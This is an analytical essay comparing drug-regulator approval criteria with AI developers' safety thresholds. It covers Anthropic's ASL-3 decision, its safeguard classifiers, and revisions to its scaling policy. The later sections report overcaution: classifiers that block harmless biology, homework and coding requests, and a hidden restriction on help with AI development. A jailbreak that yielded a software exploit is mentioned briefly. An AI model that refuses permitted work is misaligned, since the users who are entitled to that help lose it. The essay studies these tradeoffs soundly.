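The United States now usually approves new drugs first. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's main drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 32 of them (70%) before any other country did. In *Europe’s pharmaceutical innovation gap*, Wilsdon, Sablek and colleagues (2026) compared review times for the 333 medicines that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2016 and 2025. The EMA's review took a median of 146 days longer, and was slower for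 80% of the medicines. The German drug industry's association, which wants Europe to become a more attractive market, paid for the study, but academic and government sources agree that the FDA is faster. In *PP70 Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances*, Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues (2025) found that, among medicines both agencies had approved since 2018, the FDA was more than six months ahead for 57% and the EMA for 11%.

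An average can hide this pattern. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* puts the EMA only about 0.1 years behind for drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023. That figure is a mean of differences between calendar years and includes a few extreme cases, such as a drug that Europe approved 11 years before the United States. A few old European drugs that reached the United States very late can offset many newer ones that reached Europe a few months late.

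A patient's wait for a drug depends on when the company applies as well as how fast the regulator works. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a London research organization, compares six agencies every year. RAPS reported the CIRS figures on approval times for 2024, and Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) gives the filing gap, the median time between a company's first application anywhere and its application to a given agency.

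| Agency | Median approval time, 2024 (days) | Median filing gap, drugs approved in 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 | 807 |
| United States | 356 | none (usually first) |
| Canada | 363 | 670 |
| Australia | 369 | 700 |
| European Union | 430 | 69 |
| Switzerland | 444 | 569 |

Japan had the fastest review and the longest filing gap. A faster review there could shorten a patient's wait of about three years by at most 290 days. Companies may file late because a market is small or its prices are low, which has nothing to do with the acceptance test. They may also file late because an agency asks for extra local evidence, in which case the test causes the delay even though the delay comes before the review.

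China has become the FDA's main rival for first approvals. Wilsdon and colleagues counted 711 new medicines that the American, European or Chinese regulator approved between 2016 and 2025. The FDA was first to approve 63% of them over the whole period but only 50% in 2025, when China's share reached 36%. The FDA's own figure of 70% is higher because it leaves out medicines that the FDA has not approved. Being second matters less than it did in the 1960s, when the typical American delay lasted years.

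### Faster review after 1992

The FDA's review times fell after Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay a fee with each application, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. It used the money to hire more reviewers. It had to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for priority drugs (those that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments) and 12 months for standard ones. In 1997 the standard deadline fell to 10 months. The average review time dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

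Economists treat the law as a natural experiment because it changed the speed of decisions but not the legal standard of proof. The experiment is not clean, because the agency got more staff and tighter deadlines at the same time. Deadlines make reviews faster but may make them less careful, whereas more staff should make them both faster and more accurate.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure the law's total effect. They used sales figures to estimate how much drugs were worth to patients and manufacturers, then calculated how much of that value arrived earlier because reviews were shorter. Companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. The total, $14 billion to $31 billion, was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years saved. The researchers compared this with the harm from drugs that companies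 submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. The loss was about 56,000 life-years, even assuming that the law was to blame for every withdrawal and that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

The life-years gained were converted from dollars. Dividing the total gain by $100,000 per life-year gives exactly the published range, so the estimate does not come from counting patients who lived longer. The total also includes company profits. Including them can be justified because what buyers pay for a drug partly reflects the health they expect from it, and the consumers' share alone would still come to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. But like Peltzman, Philipson and colleagues rely on sales to show what a drug was worth.

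The estimate of harm is less reliable than it looks, because it draws on the adverse events that doctors, patients and companies report to the FDA, and these reports miss most cases. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Using the medical records of a large Californian health plan, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, of which about 44% would have been fatal. The low end implies roughly 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 life-years, over ten times the supposed upper limit for all the withdrawn drugs together.

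An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody has shown that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Attributing the whole loss to the user-fee law is therefore as extreme as Philipson and colleagues' assumption about withdrawals. The Vioxx figures do show that a single false acceptance of a widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of faster access, so the law's net benefit depends on how likely such a mistake became under it.

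### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for signs that deadlines had made mistakes more likely. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline for priority drugs was in place, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. No such peak existed before the law, so reviewers were evidently hurrying to finish on time.

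They then took 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. The last-minute drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Judging by the records of the FDA's outside advisory committees, one possible cause is that deadlines rushed the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage known risks.

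An earlier version of the finding, published in 2008, reported safety problems in 14% of last-minute drugs and 3% of the others. FDA staff found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Daniel Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, said the FDA's records had missed many too, and published corrected figures of 15% and 5%. Those figures represent about 13 of 88 last-minute drugs and 11 of 226 others, so reclassifying a few drugs would noticeably change the result.

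*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, also challenged the 2012 version. After correcting what they called clear errors and adjusting for other plausible causes, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would then cluster just before the deadline and have more safety problems later even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues reply in part by comparing the last-minute drugs with drugs the FDA approved before 1992 after reviews of similar length, and report that the difference remains.

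More recent evidence comes from unwritten deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved during those surges later had more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had hurried most. Dangerous drugs have no obvious reason to come up for decision just before a holiday, so it is harder to attribute the pattern to difficult cases taking longer. The deadline effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

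The finding by Carpenter and colleagues does not contradict the estimate by Philipson and colleagues, who ask whether patients were better off with the user-fee law than without it. Carpenter and colleagues compare two groups of drugs reviewed under that law, and they say in a footnote that the deadlines may still bring a net benefit. If, for example, faster review saved 200,000 life-years and last-minute approvals lost 50,000, it would make sense to keep the law and redesign the deadlines. Most drugs that later receive a black-box warning stay on sale because they still do more good than harm, so the mistake was leaving the warning off the first label rather than approving the drug.

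### Drugs delayed, refused and never developed

The user-fee studies measure the harm from delaying good drugs, which is the easiest loss to estimate because the dates that determine the length of the delay are on record. If a drug saves 2,000 lives a year and arrives six months late, about 1,000 people die because of the delay. The 2,000 figure is less certain than the six months, since it depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and what else was available to them. Reviewers also use some of the time to catch bad drugs, which offsets part of the harm.

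Refusals are harder to judge. In 2025 the FDA's main drug center sent 19 refusal letters covering 18 novel drugs. Of the 46 novel drugs it approved that year, seven had needed more than one attempt. Those seven approvals are hard to reconcile with FEE's claim that regulators almost never correct a false rejection, whereas they do correct false acceptances once a drug is on the market. But an applicant that has run out of money cannot try again, and then nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake. The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in September 2025, so outsiders can at least check its reasons.

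Approvals abroad partly show what happens to refused drugs. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* reports that of the 814 approvals the FDA granted for rare-disease treatments between 2011 and 2023, 271 (33%) had no EMA authorization for the same use. Some of those may be false rejections by the EMA or false acceptances by the FDA, but many are probably neither, because companies often never apply to the EMA. Wilsdon and colleagues found that of the 175 medicines approved in the United States since 2016 but missing in Germany, companies had never submitted 117 to the EMA.

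The drugs that nobody develops are the hardest to count, because they never appear in a regulator's files. Suppose a company expects to earn $300 million from a drug if it is approved, and puts the chance of approval at 20%. The drug's expected value is $60 million, so the company will pay for a $50 million trial. If the regulator asks for a larger trial that costs $70 million, the company drops the project without filing an application. FEE points out that Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation of the best statistical cut-off omits this loss, because it assumes a fixed supply of drugs to test. Their recommendation of very large trials for milder diseases looks less attractive if some companies would respond by dropping their drugs.

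Peltzman's estimate of the shortfall in new drugs after 1962 is still the best-known attempt to measure deterrence, though its method has problems. The European figures may show a weaker form of deterrence. Wilsdon and colleagues found that, of the medicines from companies with under $1 billion in annual revenue, 92% had FDA approval and only 51% had EMA approval. Those companies also accounted for 63% of the medicines that nobody submitted to the EMA. The expense of a second application may put small companies off, but so may Europe's lower drug prices.

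How much society loses also depends on which projects companies abandon. If they drop the least promising ones, a costly test mostly removes drugs that would have failed anyway. But companies choose by expected profit, so they may also drop a good drug for a rare disease or one whose patent is about to expire.

### Who gets blamed

The "invisible graveyard" argument holds that regulators fear blame for bad approvals more than for delays, because the public can more easily see the victims of a bad approval. When a good drug is wrongly delayed, patients' families and doctors may not know that it was on its way. The history of thalidomide fits the argument well. Kelsey won a medal for holding up thalidomide, which turned out to be dangerous, but it is hard to think of an official who became famous for approving a good drug six months early.

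The argument is strongest when a drug causes a rare and striking injury. Missing limbs were so unusual that doctors noticed a cluster and traced it to thalidomide. Heart attacks are common, so the many patients whose heart attacks were caused by Vioxx could not know that the drug was responsible. Researchers could detect this harm only by comparing large groups, which is also how they estimate deaths from delay. We would therefore expect regulators to fear approving the next thalidomide much more than the next Vioxx, even though Vioxx may have killed more people.

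Carpenter and colleagues describe more fully what an agency stands to lose. The FDA wants a long-term reputation for sound scientific judgment, but it also needs money, staff and a reputation for acting promptly. Before 1992, a slow review had few immediate consequences for the agency. The user-fee law changed that, because anyone could see a missed deadline and the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The damage from a hasty approval was uncertain and might take years to emerge. The law therefore made delay the more visible failure, and officials responded by approving drugs just before the deadline.

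AIDS activists in the 1980s, who were often young, well informed and certain to die without treatment, made the victims of delay visible. In October 1988 more than a thousand of them surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and the police arrested over 170. The agency had already begun to move faster. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the first AIDS drug, AZT, after 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on the drug, and the FDA approved AZT within four months of receiving the application. In the years after the protest, the agency let patients take some experimental drugs before trials were complete and wrote rules for accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early signs of benefit.

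Pressure of this kind can also lead a regulator to approve a drug on too little evidence. In 2016 parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, campaigned for a drug called eteplirsen, whose main trial had enrolled 12 patients. FDA reviewers thought the evidence was inadequate, but a senior official, Janet Woodcock, overruled them, and the agency approved the drug.

The visibility argument therefore explains the FDA's caution better for some periods and diseases than for others. Carpenter found in 2002 that the agency tended to approve drugs sooner when the disease had well-funded patient groups and more newspaper coverage. People with pancreatic cancer, for whom Montazerhodjat and Lo's model recommended the loosest cut-off, usually die too soon after diagnosis to build an organization like the one that marched on the FDA.

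## What over-cautious AI criteria cost users, safety work and credibility

AI developers have tested models for dangerous abilities for only a few years, so their false rejections are harder to find than those of drug regulators. The clearest candidate is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with stricter safeguards than the company could show were necessary.

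Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its earlier models all had ASL-2 protections, which include training a model to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using such weapons. To avoid ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, the company had to rule out this ability, as it had for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

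Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the extra safeguards if further testing put the model below the threshold. It also applied them because it expected a later model to need them and wanted practice in running them. Opus 4 is an imperfect example of a false rejection, since Anthropic would have gained that practice even if the model was harmless.

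### What ASL-3 required

Half of the new safeguards were meant to stop customers from getting weapons help from the model. Separate language models called classifiers check each request and answer in real time and block dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable uses, then generated example conversations of each kind. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Someone would have to ask the model a long series of questions to get enough help to make one, so Anthropic worried less about a user extracting one fact than about a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards. It offered rewards to anyone who found one.

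The other half protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

Opus 4 went on sale with these protections, so the decision did not keep the model from anyone. It did burden the users whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked and the staff who built and ran the system.

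### Why the question stayed open

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon was low. It could not argue strongly that the risk was high either, because a good test score does not show that a model would provide that help. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but it called the results ambiguous.

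Anthropic did not name the trial, but one that fits the description appeared the same month, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

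Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it) and tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

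Too few people finished for the trial to settle whether AI helped, so it is weak evidence of safety. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias its results in either direction. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a novice could carry out a whole project. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and someone who had practiced more might have got more help. More powerful models were also on sale before the results came out.

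*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. These results would lead an evaluator to consider the models much more dangerous than the laboratory trial would. Laboratory trials are closer to the real threat, but they take longer and their results are noisier.

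Opus 4 may well have been a false rejection, since the trial makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely. A firmer verdict isn't possible because Anthropic's threshold said "significantly assist" without giving a number, and a 1.4-fold improvement could fall on either side of it. Even after a perfect trial, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the measured improvement counted as significant assistance.

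With newer models, the uncertainty has moved to the next threshold, which concerns help that would raise a second-tier state weapons program to the standard of the best. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of it but found the rule-out "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it had little access to information about such programs. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its assessments of the more powerful Claude Fable 5 did show significant help to a malicious user. Strong biology safeguards on that model are therefore harder to call a false rejection, although they still block many harmless questions.

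### Harmless requests that get blocked

A classifier's false positives are the harmless requests it blocks. Every release since Opus 4 has involved choosing how many to tolerate.

The first published figures were low. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. For Opus 4, Anthropic said only that the extra computing was "moderate" and that it had significantly reduced false positives since the research stage.

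Even when a classifier has a low false-rejection rate, nearly every request it blocks can be harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from someone trying to build a weapon. A classifier that catches that request and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest stops about 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one. By the cost-ratio rule, the classifier is worthwhile if answering the dangerous request would do more than 380 times as much harm, on average, as blocking a harmless one. That condition is easy to meet if answers could contribute to an epidemic, but harder if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

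With Fable 5, in June 2026, Anthropic accepted far more false positives so that it could release the model sooner. When a classifier fires on a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes people who use the model for code or spreadsheets. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. In one small outside test, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. It blocked every question about high-school biology and none about mathematics or philosophy.

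| 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but for most biology and chemistry requests |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns after a suspension, with a new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless requests flagged in routine coding |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 launches | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

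The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes the initial result as "a flood of false positives". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends blocking almost all of biology at launch on the grounds that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. If those were the only options, blocking biology was the less harmful false rejection, because it mainly affected biologists and let programmers and accountants have the model on time.

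The August improvement mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result. Nearly all biology requests had been blocked before, so if users kept asking the same mix of questions, an 85% cut means about 15% still went to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic intended to block many of those requests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design can be used for either medicine or weapons, and the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

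Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that part of the September reduction came from letting the model search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked. That part reflects a narrower rule about what to block, and only the rest could come from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. Because the new model is better at hacking, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers, which were still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5.

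Scientists can get much worse help when a request goes to the weaker model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and the weaker Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The test is not specific to biology, so the gap for a biologist could be larger or smaller. Users also pay for requests that a biology classifier on the newer Opus models stops before any answer appears. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories where false positives are rarest.

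Exemptions reduce the loss for people who can get them. In 2025 Anthropic began exempting organizations from some classifier actions after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. For Fable 5 it promised biologists a separate access program, which had enrolled its first participants by the time Fable 5.1 came out in September. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, and only US organizations had access at that point. Life-science researchers can now apply for the advanced abilities of the latest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A graduate student, or a small laboratory abroad, will probably find it harder to pass the checks than a large drug company.

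The most damaging false rejection of the summer may have been one that Anthropic did not choose. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

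Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but produces more false positives in ordinary coding. The company has an interest in playing down a failure of its own safeguards. If its comparison is right, though, users lost access for almost three weeks and then had more interruptions, even though attackers could get what was blocked from several other models.

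### What else the safety staff could have done

Strict requirements also take time from people who could be reducing some other risk. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, but it has not said what work they stopped doing.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, argues that this kind of diversion can make a company less safe. His main example is information security. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on outgoing data. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He also doubts that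 preventing the theft of weights should have taken priority over other security work.

The standard was also unclear. Some employees thought it required protection even against sophisticated colleagues with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read it as a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the data limits.

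Karnofsky expected the problem to get worse at higher levels, where the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to build that within about two years unless Anthropic paused or greatly slowed its work. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He thinks requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ones he criticizes came from asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them.

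His account also contains good evidence in the policy's favor. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required them. Engineers then had to fit them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while other employees handled complaints and exemption requests. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic also credits the policy with its stronger safeguards and says it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

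Even the data limits had the side effect of making Anthropic better at detecting attacks, because it had to learn how data moved through its systems before it could restrict the flow.

A safety requirement can produce a protection that would not otherwise exist and still leave a company more exposed than it could have been. Suppose a team spends a year on a required measure that lowers the chance of a serious breach from 5% to 4%, when fixing routine weaknesses would have lowered it to 3%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often this happened, and Karnofsky was arguing for a policy he had helped to write. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort it took. His evidence supports setting requirements that staff can understand and meet more strongly than it supports setting fewer requirements.

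### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Karnofsky also objects to strict criteria because they could damage the credibility of later warnings. A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. If the developer stopped work at that point, he expects outsiders would think it deluded and rivals would hurry to take advantage. This was one reason he supported removing Anthropic's commitment to pause, though he accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances.

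The "cry wolf" hypothesis is that people who experience false alarms respond less to the next alarm, even when it is real. Laboratory experiments support it, at least where alarms come often and people quickly learn whether each one was real. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were real. When a quarter of the alarms are real, ignoring most of them is a mistake if missing a real one is more than three times as bad as answering a false one.

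A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found a weaker effect. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

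The best-known evidence from real disasters is a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter of more than 20,000 tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that where the share of recent tornado warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The most likely explanation is that people in those places took shelter less often, but the study did not observe what people did.

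Surveys disagree about whether false alarms affect behavior. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such relationship among 4,162 residents of the southeastern states, who generally thought warnings were more accurate than they are. In both studies, people's impressions of the false-alarm rate were only weakly related to the actual rate where they lived.

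Two other field studies found little sign of the effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, and concluded that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated for the next storm. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined warnings of possible collisions at US air traffic control centers in 2009. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at centers with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can check a warning on their screens, which may help them keep trusting the system.

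The cry-wolf effect is therefore real in some settings, but its size varies too much to predict how people would react if an AI developer paused. People learn within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right. When a developer restricts a model, the danger may never become visible, either because the model was harmless or because the restriction worked. More than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still could not say which explanation was correct. Outsiders would have to judge the warning by their general impression of the company, and rivals would have a financial reason to judge it harshly.

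People who hear a warning also weigh the burden of acting on it against the danger of ignoring it. Going down to the basement for 20 minutes is easy, so a sensible person will do it on weak evidence. Slowing a whole industry is expensive, so a government will want better evidence. This may be why Anthropic's precaution led some companies to add classifiers but won little support for wider action. Anthropic itself said that its uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders. This lack of evidence would have been a problem even if Anthropic had never raised a false alarm.

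The export controls of June 2026 are a small piece of evidence that officials still listen to warnings. The US government took a reported jailbreak more seriously than Anthropic thought it deserved. Anthropic responded by proposing, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks that ability covers, how easily an attacker could use the jailbreak and how easily others could find it. Such a graded warning resembles the probability forecast given to LeClerc and Joslyn's participants, and it would let officials respond to a minor finding without taking a model off the market.

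Everyday false positives resemble the laboratory alarms more closely than a pause does, because the same users meet them repeatedly. A user whose harmless homework question is flagged can recognize the mistake at once. Hidden restrictions seem to anger people even more. At launch, Fable 5 also limited its help with developing advanced language models, and users could not see when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologized and agreed to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

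## Erosion: loosening the rule under competition

Users who dislike false rejections can complain or buy from someone else, and a developer that wrote its own acceptance test can respond by rewriting it. Erosion is a loosening of the written rule that owes more to this kind of pressure than to anything people have learned about the danger. An honest correction can look the same on paper. A rule may demand a measurement that nobody knows how to make, or guard against a threat that turns out to be small, and then it should change. Three questions help to tell the two apart:

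- Did the change come just before the rule would have stopped or delayed something?
- Did new evidence prompt it?
- Did the people who changed the rule add anything in exchange?

The timing of a change, the evidence for it and any safeguards added in exchange never show conclusively whether a loosening is an honest correction or a response to competition. People often discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, so an honest correction may also come at the last moment. New evidence can concern the cost of caution as well as the danger. Under the cost-ratio rule, learning that false rejections cost more than expected is a legitimate reason to loosen a test, but a company that bears that cost is likely to overestimate it. An added safeguard makes up for a loosening only if it does some of what the stricter test did. A published report, for example, helps outsiders judge a release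 but does not stop it.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest frontier safety framework, and the company publishes a list of changes to it. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions, the first in September 2023.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter, or was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold safety margin | A threshold for AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards |
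| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied commitment to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation; one AI-research threshold instead of two | Public safety goals; Risk Reports; a sabotage threshold |
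| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | A statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | An oversight trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | For novel weapons, a model must replace scarce experts, not just help significantly | The same threshold covers attacks as harmful as Covid-19, not only far worse ones |
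| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that merely offsets a slowdown does not count as acceleration; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a public report |

The 2024 revision looks mostly like a correction. After a year of trying to follow its first policy, Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and that nobody could predict a model's progress well enough to set a precise safety margin. It could hardly have learned either without trying. But it also admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and, in one area, had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin. In the revision, Anthropic therefore relaxed two requirements it had just missed. In exchange, it added a new threshold and required a written case that each model was far enough from danger.

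In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. The promise was about to fall due, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 about seven weeks later. Its reason for dropping the promise was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. The loss was modest, because the same revision set a higher threshold for weapons and promised a review of the whole list at every upgrade.

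The change of May 14, 2025 is harder to defend. It came eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard for protecting its weights. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign government, sophisticated or not.

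Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. Neither point was new in May 2025. The argument also overlooks that an insider could publish the weights, which would let anyone run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic added nothing in exchange and described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

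This looks like erosion on all three questions, though the practical effect may have been small. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had too little time to guard against sophisticated insiders, it may have had to choose between changing the standard and delaying the model.

### The end of the implied pause

Anthropic's 2025 policy was, in its own words, a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready, but there had always been an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without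 equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had. The next step up, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers and is now only a recommendation for the industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

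The timing was better than in May 2025. No model had yet reached the levels that required the stronger security, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before one did. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year. But he also wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, which he thought was too soon for the required security, so the company could see that the rule might soon stop a model.

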